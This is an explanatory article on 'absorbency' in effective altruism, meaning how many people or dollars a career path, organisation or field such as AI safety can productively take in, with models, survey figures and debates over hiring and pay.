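# Absorbency: how much money and talent a field can productively take in

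## What absorbency means and how the word entered effective altruism

In effective altruism, absorbency is how many more people or dollars a career path, an organisation or a whole field can take in while each addition still does enough good to be worth it. When discussing money, writers more often call this "absorptive capacity". Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and working time do the most good, and then act on the answer. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes it as a social and ideological movement as well as a philanthropic one. Much of its public argument takes place on the EA Forum, a discussion website, and many members take career advice from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that studies which jobs do the most good.

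The definition depends on the difference between average and marginal value. Marginal value is the good that the next person or dollar does, and it usually falls as a field fills up. Measuring absorbency requires first choosing a bar, the lowest marginal value at which an employer still hires or a funder still makes a grant. A reader's comment under Joey Savoie's *High absorbency career paths* (2022), the Forum post that made the word popular, gives a toy example that shows why. In career A, the first person adds 1,000 units of value and each later one adds 10 fewer than the last. In career B, the first person adds 200 units and each later one adds 1 fewer. The 81st person in A adds 200 units, the same as the first person in B, and from there on it is best to send about ten people to B for each one sent to A.

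Forum writers use "absorbency" to mean either how slowly a path's returns fall as people join or how many people it can take before returns drop below some bar. The commenter used the first sense in suggesting that B has "higher absorbency", since its returns fall more slowly. By headcount, the ranking depends on the bar. At a bar of 150 units, A has room for 86 people and B for only 51, but at a bar of 100, A has room for 91 and B for 101. *Building backwards* models a path's total impact as impact per person times absorbency, which only makes sense if absorbency is a headcount.

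The total a field can absorb is also different from how much it can absorb each year. A field might have a use for a thousand researchers but be able to train and supervise only fifty a year. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar distinction on the supply side, between the stock of money and people committed to the movement and the share of that stock in use in any one year. One reason he gave for sometimes letting the stock grow was that it takes time to build grantmaking capacity, meaning people who can find, investigate and recommend grants.

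A field can also have room in theory for more money and people than it can take in practice. Another reader of Savoie's post had heard people in the movement say that a sixth of all the money and staff in AI ought to go to safety. That would make room for a great many people, but the reader pointed out that most of those jobs did not exist yet.

### Room for more funding and talent gaps

Donors ran into the problem before job-seekers did. GiveWell recommends charities based on evidence of their results, and on 15 December 2009 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published *An essential question that no one is asking charities*. A charity may run a proven programme cheaply and still be a poor choice for the next donation, because that donation would pay for something else. Karnofsky called this the question of "room for more funding". By GiveWell's analysis, Smile Train, which pays doctors to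 repair cleft lips and palates, was short of doctors rather than money, and over half its funds went to activities far from the one in its appeals. The Aravind Eye Care System restored people's sight so cheaply that fees from paying patients covered the free operations, so donations went to separate programmes, such as spectacles and free food.

A reader raised a harder case in the comments. VillageReach, then GiveWell's top-rated charity, had had one great success, a vaccination programme in Mozambique, but small new donations would help it look into vaccination in other countries. GiveWell answered that it was willing to recommend such a charity if its plans were credible given its record and it could document how the new work went. On this view, an organisation can have room for more funding even when its best programme has none left.

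Two days later Karnofsky set out some tests in GiveWell's *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"*. One was whether a charity was large enough to "absorb substantial additional funds". That verb later gave effective altruism the noun "absorbency". GiveWell also looked for spending that had grown over time, and for reserves in proportion to the charity's size, since growing reserves suggest that a charity cannot use more money productively. Asking charities directly worked badly, because they tended to tell funders what they thought funders wanted to hear, and guessed wrong about what that was.

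Room for more funding is roughly absorbency for money, and it raises the same problem of where to set the threshold. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, explains it through diminishing returns and treats how steeply returns must fall before a charity has "no room" as a matter of definition. It also cites Max Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument that returns generally diminish smoothly, so a curve of impact against funding is clearer than a single "gap".

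In November 2015, Todd's *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, published by 80,000 Hours, criticised the movement for putting too much weight on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Todd defines a cause as constrained by a talent when a paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. *Constraints on effective altruism*, on the EA Forum, illustrates the difference between talent and funding constraints with two organisations of ten staff. The talent-constrained organisation has $5 million a year but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The funding-constrained one has under $1 million and good applicants it cannot afford. Most real organisations lie somewhere between.

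Todd's examples included AI safety research, which aims to prevent advanced AI from doing great harm. Elon Musk had just given the field $10 million. Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had added only $1 million because it judged this enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd expected donations to rise much faster than the supply of trained people, unless the movement came to "disproportionately absorb new direct workers". He thought absorbing them would be slow, since newcomers need skills, funders need to trust them, and organisations need to grow. On the other side, a Forum post had argued that in the long run 50 to 80 per cent of the movement should earn to give, mainly because the Against Malaria Foundation can take millions of dollars but needs only a couple of people to run it.

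The phrase "talent gap" misled many readers, so 80,000 Hours published a clarification in November 2018 and added a notice to the 2015 article the following April. *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* explained that fields rarely lack talent in general; they lack people with particular skills, such as machine-learning researchers who also understand the safety problem. Posts that require a narrower profile are harder to fill, so a talent gap "may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute". A talent-constrained field can therefore have low absorbency, because it can be desperate for staff but have no place for nearly everyone who applies.

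The clarification also described organisations that had enough money and applicants but were limited by management time or uncertainty about their own plans. It reported that some were increasing their capacity to "absorb new staff" as they worked out those plans and set up management teams, and that academia, government and companies could take far more people than EA non-profits.

### Looking for a scalable use of people

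A year before that clarification, Robert Wiblin interviewed Nick Beckstead for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017). Wiblin asked whether effective altruism should aim to be a mass movement or something closer to a research community of thousands or tens of thousands of people. Beckstead, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, leaned towards the smaller version for the time being, because the community did not have "a scalable use of a lot of people". He contrasted this with Teach for America, which recruits large numbers of graduates, trains them all for the same job and sends them into American schools. Effective altruism's nearest equivalent was earning to give. The community's most valuable roles were not standardised, and Beckstead doubted that AI strategy needed 2,000 people.

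That remark stuck with a listener who had joined Teach First, the British counterpart of Teach for America. In February 2019, Alex Lawsen's *Can the EA community copy Teach for America?* named the missing thing "Task Y". People who cannot choose their whole career on EA grounds should be able to do it usefully. It should be clearly effective, not become much less effective as more people take it up, and have good effects that are obvious to the person doing it. The requirement that it stay effective as numbers grow describes high absorbency in the sense of a slope, without using the term.

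Lawsen did not propose a candidate. Regular donations seemed too passive to keep people involved, and people who might otherwise have gone further could settle for an easy task. Commenters also doubted that a single task would work. One knew of nothing that could "easily absorb hundreds of people" with a standard training course, and proposed dozens of small projects instead. Another thought the movement's needs were too varied for any one Task Y, but expected to find scalable work within particular causes.

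Jan Kulveit's *What to do with people?* (2019), published two weeks later, treated the shortage of places as a problem of organisation. Kulveit wrote that effective altruism did not know how to use even thousands of people, apart from earning to give, although there was always more work than people to do it. He blamed this on members being good at ranking options and similar to one another. Several hundred graduates with similar degrees would therefore compare their options, reach the same answer and all apply to be research analysts at Open Philanthropy, while other organisations struggled to fill specialised posts.

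Kulveit's remedy was to build "hierarchical networked structures", which split a large problem into parts, give each part to a group, and link the groups through coordinators. Coordinating ten thousand people directly is very hard, and coordinating 200 local groups is still difficult, but five to 25 regional coordinators can manage it by each handling the groups in their own region. Kulveit guessed that career advice organised this way could reach about a hundred times as many people as a single organisation that selects a promising few. He acknowledged that some tasks may not be divisible, and that large structures are hard to redirect once they are under way.

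When a reader objected that earning to give already looked endlessly scalable, someone asked in reply how much more good would get done if Open Philanthropy had another billion dollars. Money, too, needs people and structures to direct it. Kulveit offered no test of his proposal, and the hundredfold figure is only a guess. His post is still useful, because if capacity depends on how a movement organises itself, low absorbency in one year need not be permanent.

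EA Forum editors gathered these discussions under one tag, *Scalably using labour*. The tag covers the movement's ability to assign many people to valuable work and to recommend valuable actions to large parts of the population. It includes Task Y as a narrower topic, and the claim that the real shortage is of people who can vet projects. Its edit history shows that it existed by May 2021, about a year before the word "absorbency" was used for the subject.

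### The word itself

Savoie, of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, published his post on 11 April 2022. He argued that career advice compares jobs from one person's point of view and neglects how many people each job can take. He introduced "high absorbency" as "a less commonly used phrase in EA", so presumably it was already in use in conversation or in comments. The noun can't be traced further back in writing, since no earlier title on the tag's list contains "absorbency". "Absorptive capacity" does not appear in a title there until July 2026. The verb is much older, as GiveWell's test of 2009 shows.

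Readers immediately began using the word. One proposed absorbency as a fourth factor alongside importance, tractability and neglectedness, which effective altruists commonly use to compare problems. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation already considered absorbency in its recommendations, and said this was one reason it ranked "public intellectual" lower than it otherwise might.

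Later posts linked to Savoie's. In 2024 they included the announcement that Charity Entrepreneurship was renaming itself Ambitious Impact, the launch of its Founding to Give programme for people who want to start high-growth companies, and a study of job-seekers' experiences in effective altruism. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* also linked to it in October 2025 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). These links are weak evidence that Savoie's vocabulary spread, since an author can cite a post without adopting its terms. Founding to Give does fit Savoie's scheme, which counted for-profit entrepreneurship as a high-absorbency path.

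The term "absorptive capacity" is older than its use in effective altruism. In management research it goes back to a 1990 paper by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who used it to mean a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. Economists who study foreign aid use it to mean the amount of aid a country can spend well before returns decline, which is much closer to the EA sense. The posts by Savoie, Lawsen and Kulveit draw on neither literature.

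In 2026 the discussion returned to money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had written of a "third wave" of American philanthropy, and *The grown-ups aren’t coming*, a Forum post, summarises the forecast that stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would bring effective philanthropy many billions of dollars a year. Nick Allardice, who heads the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, replied in *The Absorption Problem* that most of the social sector could not credibly claim to use much more money well and quickly. Morgan Fairless wrote in *What if the third wave is a puddle?* (2026) that the worry was most apparent in animal welfare, which has far fewer organisations and little good evidence on what would work at a larger scale. But in a discussion of a *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a GiveWell employee, writing in a personal capacity, warned donors against relying on rules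 of thumb about GiveWell's "likely absorptive capacity", because nobody yet knew how it would behave with that much money.

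## How many people a career path can use

Savoie's case for counting places in a career rests on a small model in *High absorbency career paths*. A hundred people are choosing between careers A and B. A has room for two newcomers. B has room for 100, but each person there does half as much good as a person in A. A third career, C, does no good. All 100 people see that A is better and apply, and two get in. Savoie believes that rejection stops many of the others from turning to B, and that they drift into C instead, often planning to try for A again later.

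If each person in A does one unit of good, each person in B does half a unit, and each person in C does none, then two people in A and 98 in B do 51 units in total. If everyone ignores A and chooses B, the total is 50. If everyone tries for A and the 98 rejected applicants end up in C, it is 2. Filling the two places in A therefore adds only one unit, while having the other 98 people in B instead of C adds 49.

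### What rejected applicants do next

Suppose a share *f* of the 98 go on to B after being rejected. If everyone tries for A, the total is then 2 + 49*f* units, which exceeds 50 only when *f* is above about 98 per cent. At most one of the 98 can drift into C, because two would bring the total to exactly 50. So, at least with these numbers, Savoie's conclusion holds even if rejection is not devastating.

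If a person in A does *r* times as much good as a person in B, it is better for everyone to try for A when *f* exceeds (100 − 2*r*)/98. This threshold falls as *r* rises.

| Good done per person in A, relative to B | Share of rejected applicants who must go on to B |
|---|---|
| 2 times (Savoie's figure) | 98% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 10 times | 82% |
| 20 times | 61% |
| 50 times | 0% |

If a job in A does fifty times as much good as one in B, the two people in A do as much good as 100 people in B, whatever happens to the rest. Someone who thinks the best jobs are dozens of times better than the next best can therefore accept everything Savoie says about rejection and still want everybody to apply. Savoie chose the factor of two for illustration and did not estimate the real one. The value of zero for career C is also an extreme. A rejected applicant who takes a job half as good as B still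 adds half as much to the total as someone in B.

No published study seems to have followed rejected applicants to measure *f*. *Thank You For Your Time* (2024) comes closest. It surveyed 91 people in August and September 2023 and interviewed 19 of them. All were looking for high-impact work, mainly at EA organisations. Of the 84 who described their feelings about the search, 75 reported negative ones such as stress, frustration and hopelessness. The interviewees had been searching for four months on average, and one had been searching for three years. Earlier Forum posts cited in the study suggest that employers reject between 47 and 124 people for each role.

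This is good evidence that rejection is common and that people take it hard. We can't learn much from it about where they go afterwards, because the author recruited respondents through EA discussion channels and careers groups. People who had happily moved into government jobs or given up on effective altruism were unlikely to see the survey.

Other accounts fit Savoie's premise but don't quantify it. *The career and the community* (2019) describes talented people, especially recent graduates, who heard that the movement was short of talent, could not find EA jobs and became disillusioned. *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* (2025) treats repeated rejection as normal in an EA career. It also mentions other options that the writer turned down along the way. Savoie's model leaves out the possibility that some people may give up a place in B before A has rejected them.

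*Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online team*, by a former hiring manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives some counter-examples among unsuccessful candidates. One became a contractor doing similar work for the same team. Two received grants, one to work independently and the other to build up skills. Another wrote that an encouraging rejection letter had led her to attend a conference the next day, which eventually led to a job elsewhere. The manager picked these cases to make a point, so they aren't evidence about the typical applicant at an organisation that received over 100 applications a month. They do show that *f* is above zero and that employers can raise it.

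Some searches last so long that a value as high as 98 per cent would be surprising. Savoie's conclusion therefore looks safe if A is about twice as good as B, but doubtful if A is twenty times as good.

### Impact per person times absorbency

Savoie's remedy is mostly an attempt to raise *f*. People would still apply for scarce jobs, but he wants the movement to respect and support a few careers that have plenty of room, so that rejected applicants have somewhere good to go. He lists policy work, for-profit entrepreneurship and earning to give as high-absorbency paths, and founding charities, working for an EA organisation and AI safety research as low-absorbency ones. He made the judgement about AI safety research in 2022, and the field has grown since.

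Savoie also expected careers with many openings to help those with few. His organisation trains charity founders, and he observed that applicants who believe nothing else counts tend not to reapply after a rejection or tell their friends about the programme. A respected alternative would make it easier to encourage uncertain candidates to apply. There is also less point in attracting 100 new members to the movement if the favoured careers can use only a handful.

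In a talk at a London conference in 2024, Savoie applied his formula of impact per person times absorbency to Founding to Give, whose participants start companies in order to donate. His hypothetical figures were $50,000 of impact per person and room for 500 people, for a total of $25 million. He put the value of a charity founder in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $250,000 each, 100 founders would match that total. Savoie thought that shortages of money, staff and promising ideas would limit the number of new charities.

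Multiplying by 500 in the formula assumes that the last founder does as much good as the first, and that 500 capable people want to start companies. Savoie acknowledged that the programme was an experiment and might not lead to anything for its participants.

He was firmer about another condition, that a path must be open to many people in practice. The world has about 125 presidents, he said, but that doesn't mean 125 places for effective altruists, since hardly anyone can get the job. A high-absorbency path needs many positions and entry requirements that many people can meet. Savoie found that such paths usually lie outside the movement's own organisations. He rated research as medium, but said this depended on which employers one counts. The top five EA organisations have few posts, but there are considerably more if development think tanks are included.

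Absorbency therefore depends partly on training and guidance. Savoie called for "on-ramps", programmes that help people who already have most of what a career requires take the last step into it. An on-ramp can increase the number of people able to fill existing positions, though it can't create more presidencies. Some on-ramps can themselves use only a few people, such as his organisation's course for grantmakers, which had a use for perhaps 12 a year.

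### Is absorbency just diminishing returns?

The reader who proposed the toy example of a 1,000-unit career and a 200-unit career was asking Savoie whether "absorbency" is only another name for the rate at which returns diminish. (The comment puts the 81st person in A at 190 units, but the figure should be 200.)

In the reader's example, returns fall ten times as fast in A, the 1,000-unit career, as in B, so B has room for more people when the bar is low. At a bar of 50 units, B has room for 151 people and A for 96. They have equal room at a bar of about 111 units, and A has more room above that.

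The bar isn't needed when dividing up a known number of people. A movement of 100 people would do the most good with 82 in A and 18 in B. With 200 people, the best split would be 91 in A and 109 in B, so only nine of the second hundred would go to A. In this sense, Savoie's advice suits a large movement better than a small one. B has room for more people, so it matters more as the number to place grows, even though the first person in B adds only a fifth as much as the first person in A.

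Savoie's model is an extreme case of diminishing returns. The second person in A adds a full unit and the third adds nothing, because there is no third job. But a curve of returns describes only the people who get in. It leaves out the 98 who apply, fail and then do something less useful, who account for nearly all the loss in the model. It also doesn't show how many people could meet the entry requirements. Absorbency in Savoie's sense covers the returns from people who get in, the losses from those who fail, and the number who could qualify, so it is broader than diminishing returns and harder to measure.

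We also can't infer how many people a career path can absorb from how much money the field can use. As the EA Forum's *Diminishing returns* entry notes, an organisation or area may face different returns to extra labour than to extra capital.

### How 80,000 Hours takes absorbency into account

80,000 Hours was weighing absorbency well before its staff member Bella said so in reply to Savoie's post. In *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020), it explained that it could not widely recommend some promising careers, such as becoming a public intellectual, because they lacked "the capacity to absorb a large number of people", were particularly risky, or both. It made a similar point about historians who study long-run social change, noting that academic posts are scarce and that the humanities offer few backup options.

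80,000 Hours' later profile of the public intellectual's career, *Public communication*, still recommends the path only sometimes. It says the work is exceptionally competitive and a good fit for few people, and warns that popularising ideas badly can do harm. The low ranking therefore doesn't show how much absorbency alone counts.

Arden, then in charge of the organisation's website, gave a fuller account in a Forum discussion of the rankings. 80,000 Hours moves a path down the list, or does not write about it at all, if it is so narrow that most people cannot follow it. The staff use no formula for this. They had abandoned numerical weightings for problems because the numbers looked more precise than they were and did not drive the staff's views. However, according to an undated thread from 80,000 Hours, a career was considered for its top ten only if at least 30 people could pursue it.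 The staff then ranked the qualifying careers by impact, holding personal fit constant.

This test gives absorbency less weight than Savoie's formula does. A career with 30 places and one with 3,000 both pass, and the larger one gets no credit for its extra places. Under the formula, the smaller career would have to do 100 times as much good per person to score the same. The September 2025 online version of the 80,000 Hours list ranks careers roughly by expected impact, again with fit held constant, and does not mention absorbency among its criteria. Earning to give, one of the paths with the most room in Savoie's account, appears there in a second group that is not ranked by impact.

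### Long shots, individuals and made-up jobs

One reader of Savoie's post worried that the argument would steer people toward safe positions and leave too few attempting risky careers, in which many must try so that a few can succeed. The reader wrote that policy may have room for many people, but only a few of them will have an extraordinarily large effect.

Savoie's model can't represent this, because its 100 people are interchangeable and a larger pool of applicants brings no benefit. In reality, a larger pool lets an employer choose better people. The expected loss from each applicant beyond the first two is the good that person would have done in B, multiplied by the chance of ending up in C. If half of rejected applicants go on to B, this loss is a quarter of a unit. A wider search is worthwhile as long as each extra applicant improves the final choice by more than this, and the improvement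 shrinks as the pool grows. Job-seekers interviewed for *Thank You For Your Time* suggested that employers consider the first 100 applications and then close.

A similar disagreement arose when Arden cited the US presidency as an extreme example of a path too narrow to list. A reader replied that it might be worth pursuing even with a 0.01 per cent chance of success, since people who fall short could still control large budgets or influence policy along the way. Arden agreed that trying might be worthwhile, but didn't think that justified the staff time and reader attention an article would take. 80,000 Hours preferred options whose endpoint "at least a healthy handful of readers" could reach, and it already covered political careers in general, a much broader path that includes the presidency as one possible outcome.

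Arden's reply also helps answer the objection that what is best for a movement need not be best for one of its members. In Savoie's model, someone who is sure to take up B after a rejection loses nothing by trying for A first, however slim the odds, if applying takes little effort. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of taking up B after a rejection should try for A only if the chance of getting in is better than one in six. Someone who would certainly give up after a rejection needs a better than even chance. An adviser who knows the applicant can allow for these differences. An organisation that publishes one list for thousands of readers has to go by the average, so it can reasonably leave out a career that it would urge on a particular person. Savoie asked for both perspectives and did not want his chart of how to distribute 1,000 people to replace the usual ranking.

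Another commenter suggested that some fields could deliberately inflate their absorbency. They might take on many interns in AI or biosecurity research, whose work would have roughly no net value at first but would give them skills and make them stronger candidates for later jobs. This would immediately raise absorbency measured by headcount, but absorbency measured by the good each person does would rise only if the training proved useful, which depends on what places are available afterwards. If career A still has two places, better-prepared applicants will compete harder for them without adding a third. The plan is more promising where experienced people are scarce. Savoie described research as such a case, with many juniors and so few seniors that organisations struggle to expand. Even there, the same few seniors would have to supervise the interns until some of the interns were ready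 to supervise others.

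## How fast organisations and AI safety can take on people

In the summer of 2018, leaders of EA organisations estimated how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. Their median answers were $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). Yet these organisations had made only about 30 to 50 hires between them over the previous year, and they sometimes turned away applicants who looked qualified. It is puzzling that they didn't hire faster if recruits were worth so much.

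### Hiring slots

80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (October 2018) suggested an explanation. The leaders had put a price on people they had already found, trained and learned to trust. They would still have to do all of this for the next recruit, who may not work out. Suppose, for illustration, that a junior employee who works out is worth $450,000, that half of recruits work out, and that finding and training each one takes $200,000 worth of senior staff time. Each attempt then gains only $25,000 on average, and a manager could easily have a better use for their time.

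Growing quickly also causes trouble, because new colleagues need training and one disgruntled employee can undo the work of several good ones. An organisation that limits its growth for these reasons has a fixed number of "hiring slots" each year. Most organisations in the survey had fewer than 30 staff. One with 20 staff and a growth limit of 25 per cent a year has five slots, so if 50 good candidates apply, it rejects 45, however highly it values the staff it has. After five years at that limit it would have about 61 staff. A larger pool of applicants would let it hire better people, but not more of them.

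A commenter under the post thought "talent-constrained" described senior roles much better than junior ones. Organisations would take nearly every senior candidate who met their very high bar, because such people need little supervision and can often manage others. Junior recruits need a lot of supervision, and even a full-time manager could not supervise dozens of them.

The dollar figures are weak evidence, and 80,000 Hours had little confidence in them. Respondents answered quickly, and some may have had the previous year's results in mind. The question did not ask them to consider what else the employee or the money could have achieved. A leader might also name a huge sum simply because extra donations would make little difference to their organisation. Even without the top and bottom tenth of answers, the figures for a junior hire ranged from $60,000 to $3.2 million.

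80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) reported medians of $250,000 and $1 million from a similar question in a survey of 38 people. The medians rose between the two surveys while the averages fell, which is not surprising with about 25 rough guesses in each. Eighteen respondents to the 2017 survey also estimated how much more good their organisation would do with twice the funding or twice the talent pool. Their answers averaged 36 per cent for funding and 48 per cent for talent. They wanted people more than money, but by a much smaller margin than the dollar figures suggest.

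The later *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked more useful questions. Organisations put the average value of filling a post rather than leaving it empty at $272,222 for a junior role and $1.45 million for a senior one. They put the average value of hiring their first choice rather than their second at $88,737 and $455,278, about a third as much. Someone deciding whether to accept an offer should therefore use the smaller figures if the runner-up would otherwise take the job.

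### The supervision limit

Organisations can stop growing for reasons that have nothing to do with applicants. Wildeford (2024), in *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization*, lists what an organisation needs before it can add a researcher:

- enough important and neglected work for another person to do
- the strategic skill to choose that work well
- suitable researchers to hire
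- managers who can direct them
- operations staff to run hiring rounds and keep the organisation within the law
- money
- time for recruits to join, settle in and become productive
- a culture in which existing staff are comfortable with the growth

Wildeford, who was running a research organisation, writes that at least one of the eight constraints always limits growth, though which one can change. People almost never report a lack of work. A donation directly supplies only money. It can pay for managers, but somebody still has to find them, and it can't do much about the time recruits need. The list comes from experience, and Wildeford doesn't estimate how often each constraint is the one limiting growth.

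Managers are hard to supply quickly because many of them have to start as juniors. Take a field with 200 senior researchers who each supervise three juniors (all the numbers in this example are invented). Each year a quarter of the 600 juniors, 150 people, become ready to supervise others. Half of those stay in the field, which adds 75 seniors. The number of seniors therefore grows by 37.5 per cent a year:

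3 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.375

In the first year the field can take on 375 newcomers, 150 to replace the juniors who moved up or left and 225 to work under the new seniors. A thousand extra applicants would not change that, and a bigger budget would do so only if it changed one of the three numbers or brought in seniors from elsewhere.

The result is sensitive to those numbers. If each senior could supervise four juniors, growth would rise to 50 per cent. If instead three quarters of the newly ready researchers stayed, it would rise to about 56 per cent. The example also assumes that no seniors leave; if a tenth left each year, growth would fall to 27.5 per cent.

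### Newcomers to AI safety

AI safety appears to have the same shortage of supervisors. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. They therefore looked for recruits who could work almost independently and relied heavily on references from colleagues they trusted. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount restricted their hiring.

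Teichman's interviewees thought AI tools might raise the bar further, because experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they hire fewer, they will have fewer people to promote later. Teichman's report is a summary of impressions, mostly about technical work, and MATS benefits from demand for the people it trains.

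Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) draws on about three years of published material on hiring in the field and five interviews with senior operations staff. It reaches the same conclusion about supervisors, but it relies heavily on MATS, so it is not independent confirmation. Zurek also reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one of them, puts its own rate at about 3 per cent and the range for similar programmes at 1 to 5 per cent.

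Even so, Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete such fellowships in 2026. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post announcing a training programme by the organisations Kairos and Constellation, gives the same range, so this is probably one estimate rather than two. The estimate is partly extrapolated from data up to late 2024.

A 2025 count found about 1,100 people working full-time at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in the same person's estimate for 2022. The last column below gives the implied annual growth.

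| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical, such as policy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

Technical AI safety, which Savoie listed as a low-absorbency path in 2022, doubled its staff in three years. Some of the apparent growth reflects better coverage, because the 2025 list includes organisations missing from the earlier one. A curve fitted to the 2025 technical data alone gives growth of 21 per cent a year. That figure may be too low, because the curve assumes that each organisation had its present staff from the start, which inflates the numbers for the early years. The staff numbers are informed guesses from websites, LinkedIn pages and research output, and they leave out many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations.

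According to Zurek, MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of the 2026 fellows did so, the field would have to find places for 1,600 to 2,000 people. At the ratios in the example above, taking on 1,600 newcomers in a year would require about 850 seniors, more than three quarters of everyone in the 2025 count. The real mismatch is probably smaller. Researchers often go through several programmes, so the total likely counts some people twice, and MATS alumni may find work in the field more often than other fellows because the programme is prestigious.

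Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so both their admission standards and their capacity limit intake. Zurek suggests that rejection emails list similar programmes, and that applicants who narrowly miss a place at one fellowship go straight to the interview stage at another. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, provides template letters that direct people elsewhere. These are easy ways to raise the share of rejected applicants who go on to something useful, and Savoie's model depends heavily on that share.

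### Too many researchers, too few of everyone else

A field can have plenty of trained people and still lack the ones it needs. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, although leaders broadly agree that other roles are more neglected. In a survey, 25 EA leaders pointed to leadership, policy expertise and media engagement. Clay thinks the imbalance reinforces itself, because alumni of research fellowships find it easier to convince employers that they share the field's goals, even for non-research jobs. Young people choosing a career then aim for research too. Clay took up the subject after six months of unsuccessful applications, and bases the claim that leaders agree partly on conversations.

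Figures in the Kairos and Constellation post support Clay. It counts about 20 research fellowships but only seven for other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows a year. Research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract no more than five, despite hundreds of applications. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from organisations in the writers' networks, and the post advertises a programme for generalists. The post also refers to "a few thousand researchers", several times the 600 technical workers in the 2025 count, so nobody seems to know the size of the field very well.

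These shortages can also limit how many researchers the field takes on. Zurek points out that a good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers. Grantmakers are scarce as well.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) suggests that employers cause part of the shortage themselves. The study draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight hiring stages in eight months.

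Most of the career changers found the study through an earlier article on the same problem, so the study probably over-represents frustrated applicants. Employers also have some reason to be cautious. One found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, and a bad hire takes up scarce supervision. But an eight-month vacancy loses two thirds of a year's work. Organisations that believe they have only a few years to make AI safe should count that loss when they decide how careful to be in hiring.

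### Would higher pay help?

If employers can't find the people they want for years on end, perhaps they are paying too little. Naik (2014) raised this possibility in *On the concept of talent-constrained organizations*. If an organisation would give up a large donation to get a star researcher, it could offer the researcher that money instead. Naik considers five reasons why it might not:

- It may be short of cash, and so unable to spend the donations it says it would forgo.
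- Suitable people may be extremely rare.
- It may see a willingness to work for low pay as a sign of commitment.
- A high salary for one person may upset colleagues or force it to pay everyone more.
- Managers and donors may have an irrational dislike of high salaries.

Naik finds the rarity explanation unconvincing, because stars may not apply to organisations known for low pay. In a comment, the then chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, ranked the effect on colleagues first, the dislike of high salaries second and rarity third. The chief executive admitted resisting higher salaries, and thought in retrospect that the board had been right to be less timid in two cases.

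Offering a higher salary to attract one person can be expensive if colleagues' salaries have to rise too. Suppose an organisation pays ten people $100,000 each and needs to offer $150,000 to attract an eleventh. If it has to match that salary for everyone, hiring the eleventh person adds $650,000 a year to its payroll, so it could be right not to make the offer even if it values that person's work at $500,000 a year.

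*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues that low pay also puts off applicants who could earn more elsewhere, and that accepting a low salary is a poor indicator of altruism or fit for the job.

The main reply is that the market for this kind of talent works badly, so raising pay helps less than one might expect. Employers can't easily tell who is good. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave 12 people trials of several months and hired only five, although it had billions of dollars. Some of the best researchers care little about money. Research is also hard to check from outside, so employers want people who share their aims and will change direction when a project stops looking useful. High salaries may attract people who won't. Hiring is also expensive where finance firms compete for the same people. At $1 million a year each, $10 billion would employ 250 people for 40 years.

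One participant in the debate guessed that doubling salaries would enlarge the talent pool by only about 10 per cent. Another doubted that people in the movement care so little about pay. If they cared so little, most of its software engineers and consultants would already give away more than half their income, and far fewer do. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, offered itself as a counter-example because it had hired many researchers, some of whom would not otherwise have worked in the area, and could have hired more with more funding. A sceptic replied that it was too early to see useful results, and that Rethink Priorities was drawing on a limited pool of people whom others had brought into the movement.

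It is unclear how much pay matters, but it surely depends on the job. Junior research jobs already attract far more applicants than anyone can supervise, so higher salaries would mostly add applicants. Raising pay for experienced people could help more. In the example with three juniors per senior, each senior whom higher pay attracts or retains makes room for three juniors.

### Paying for managers and training

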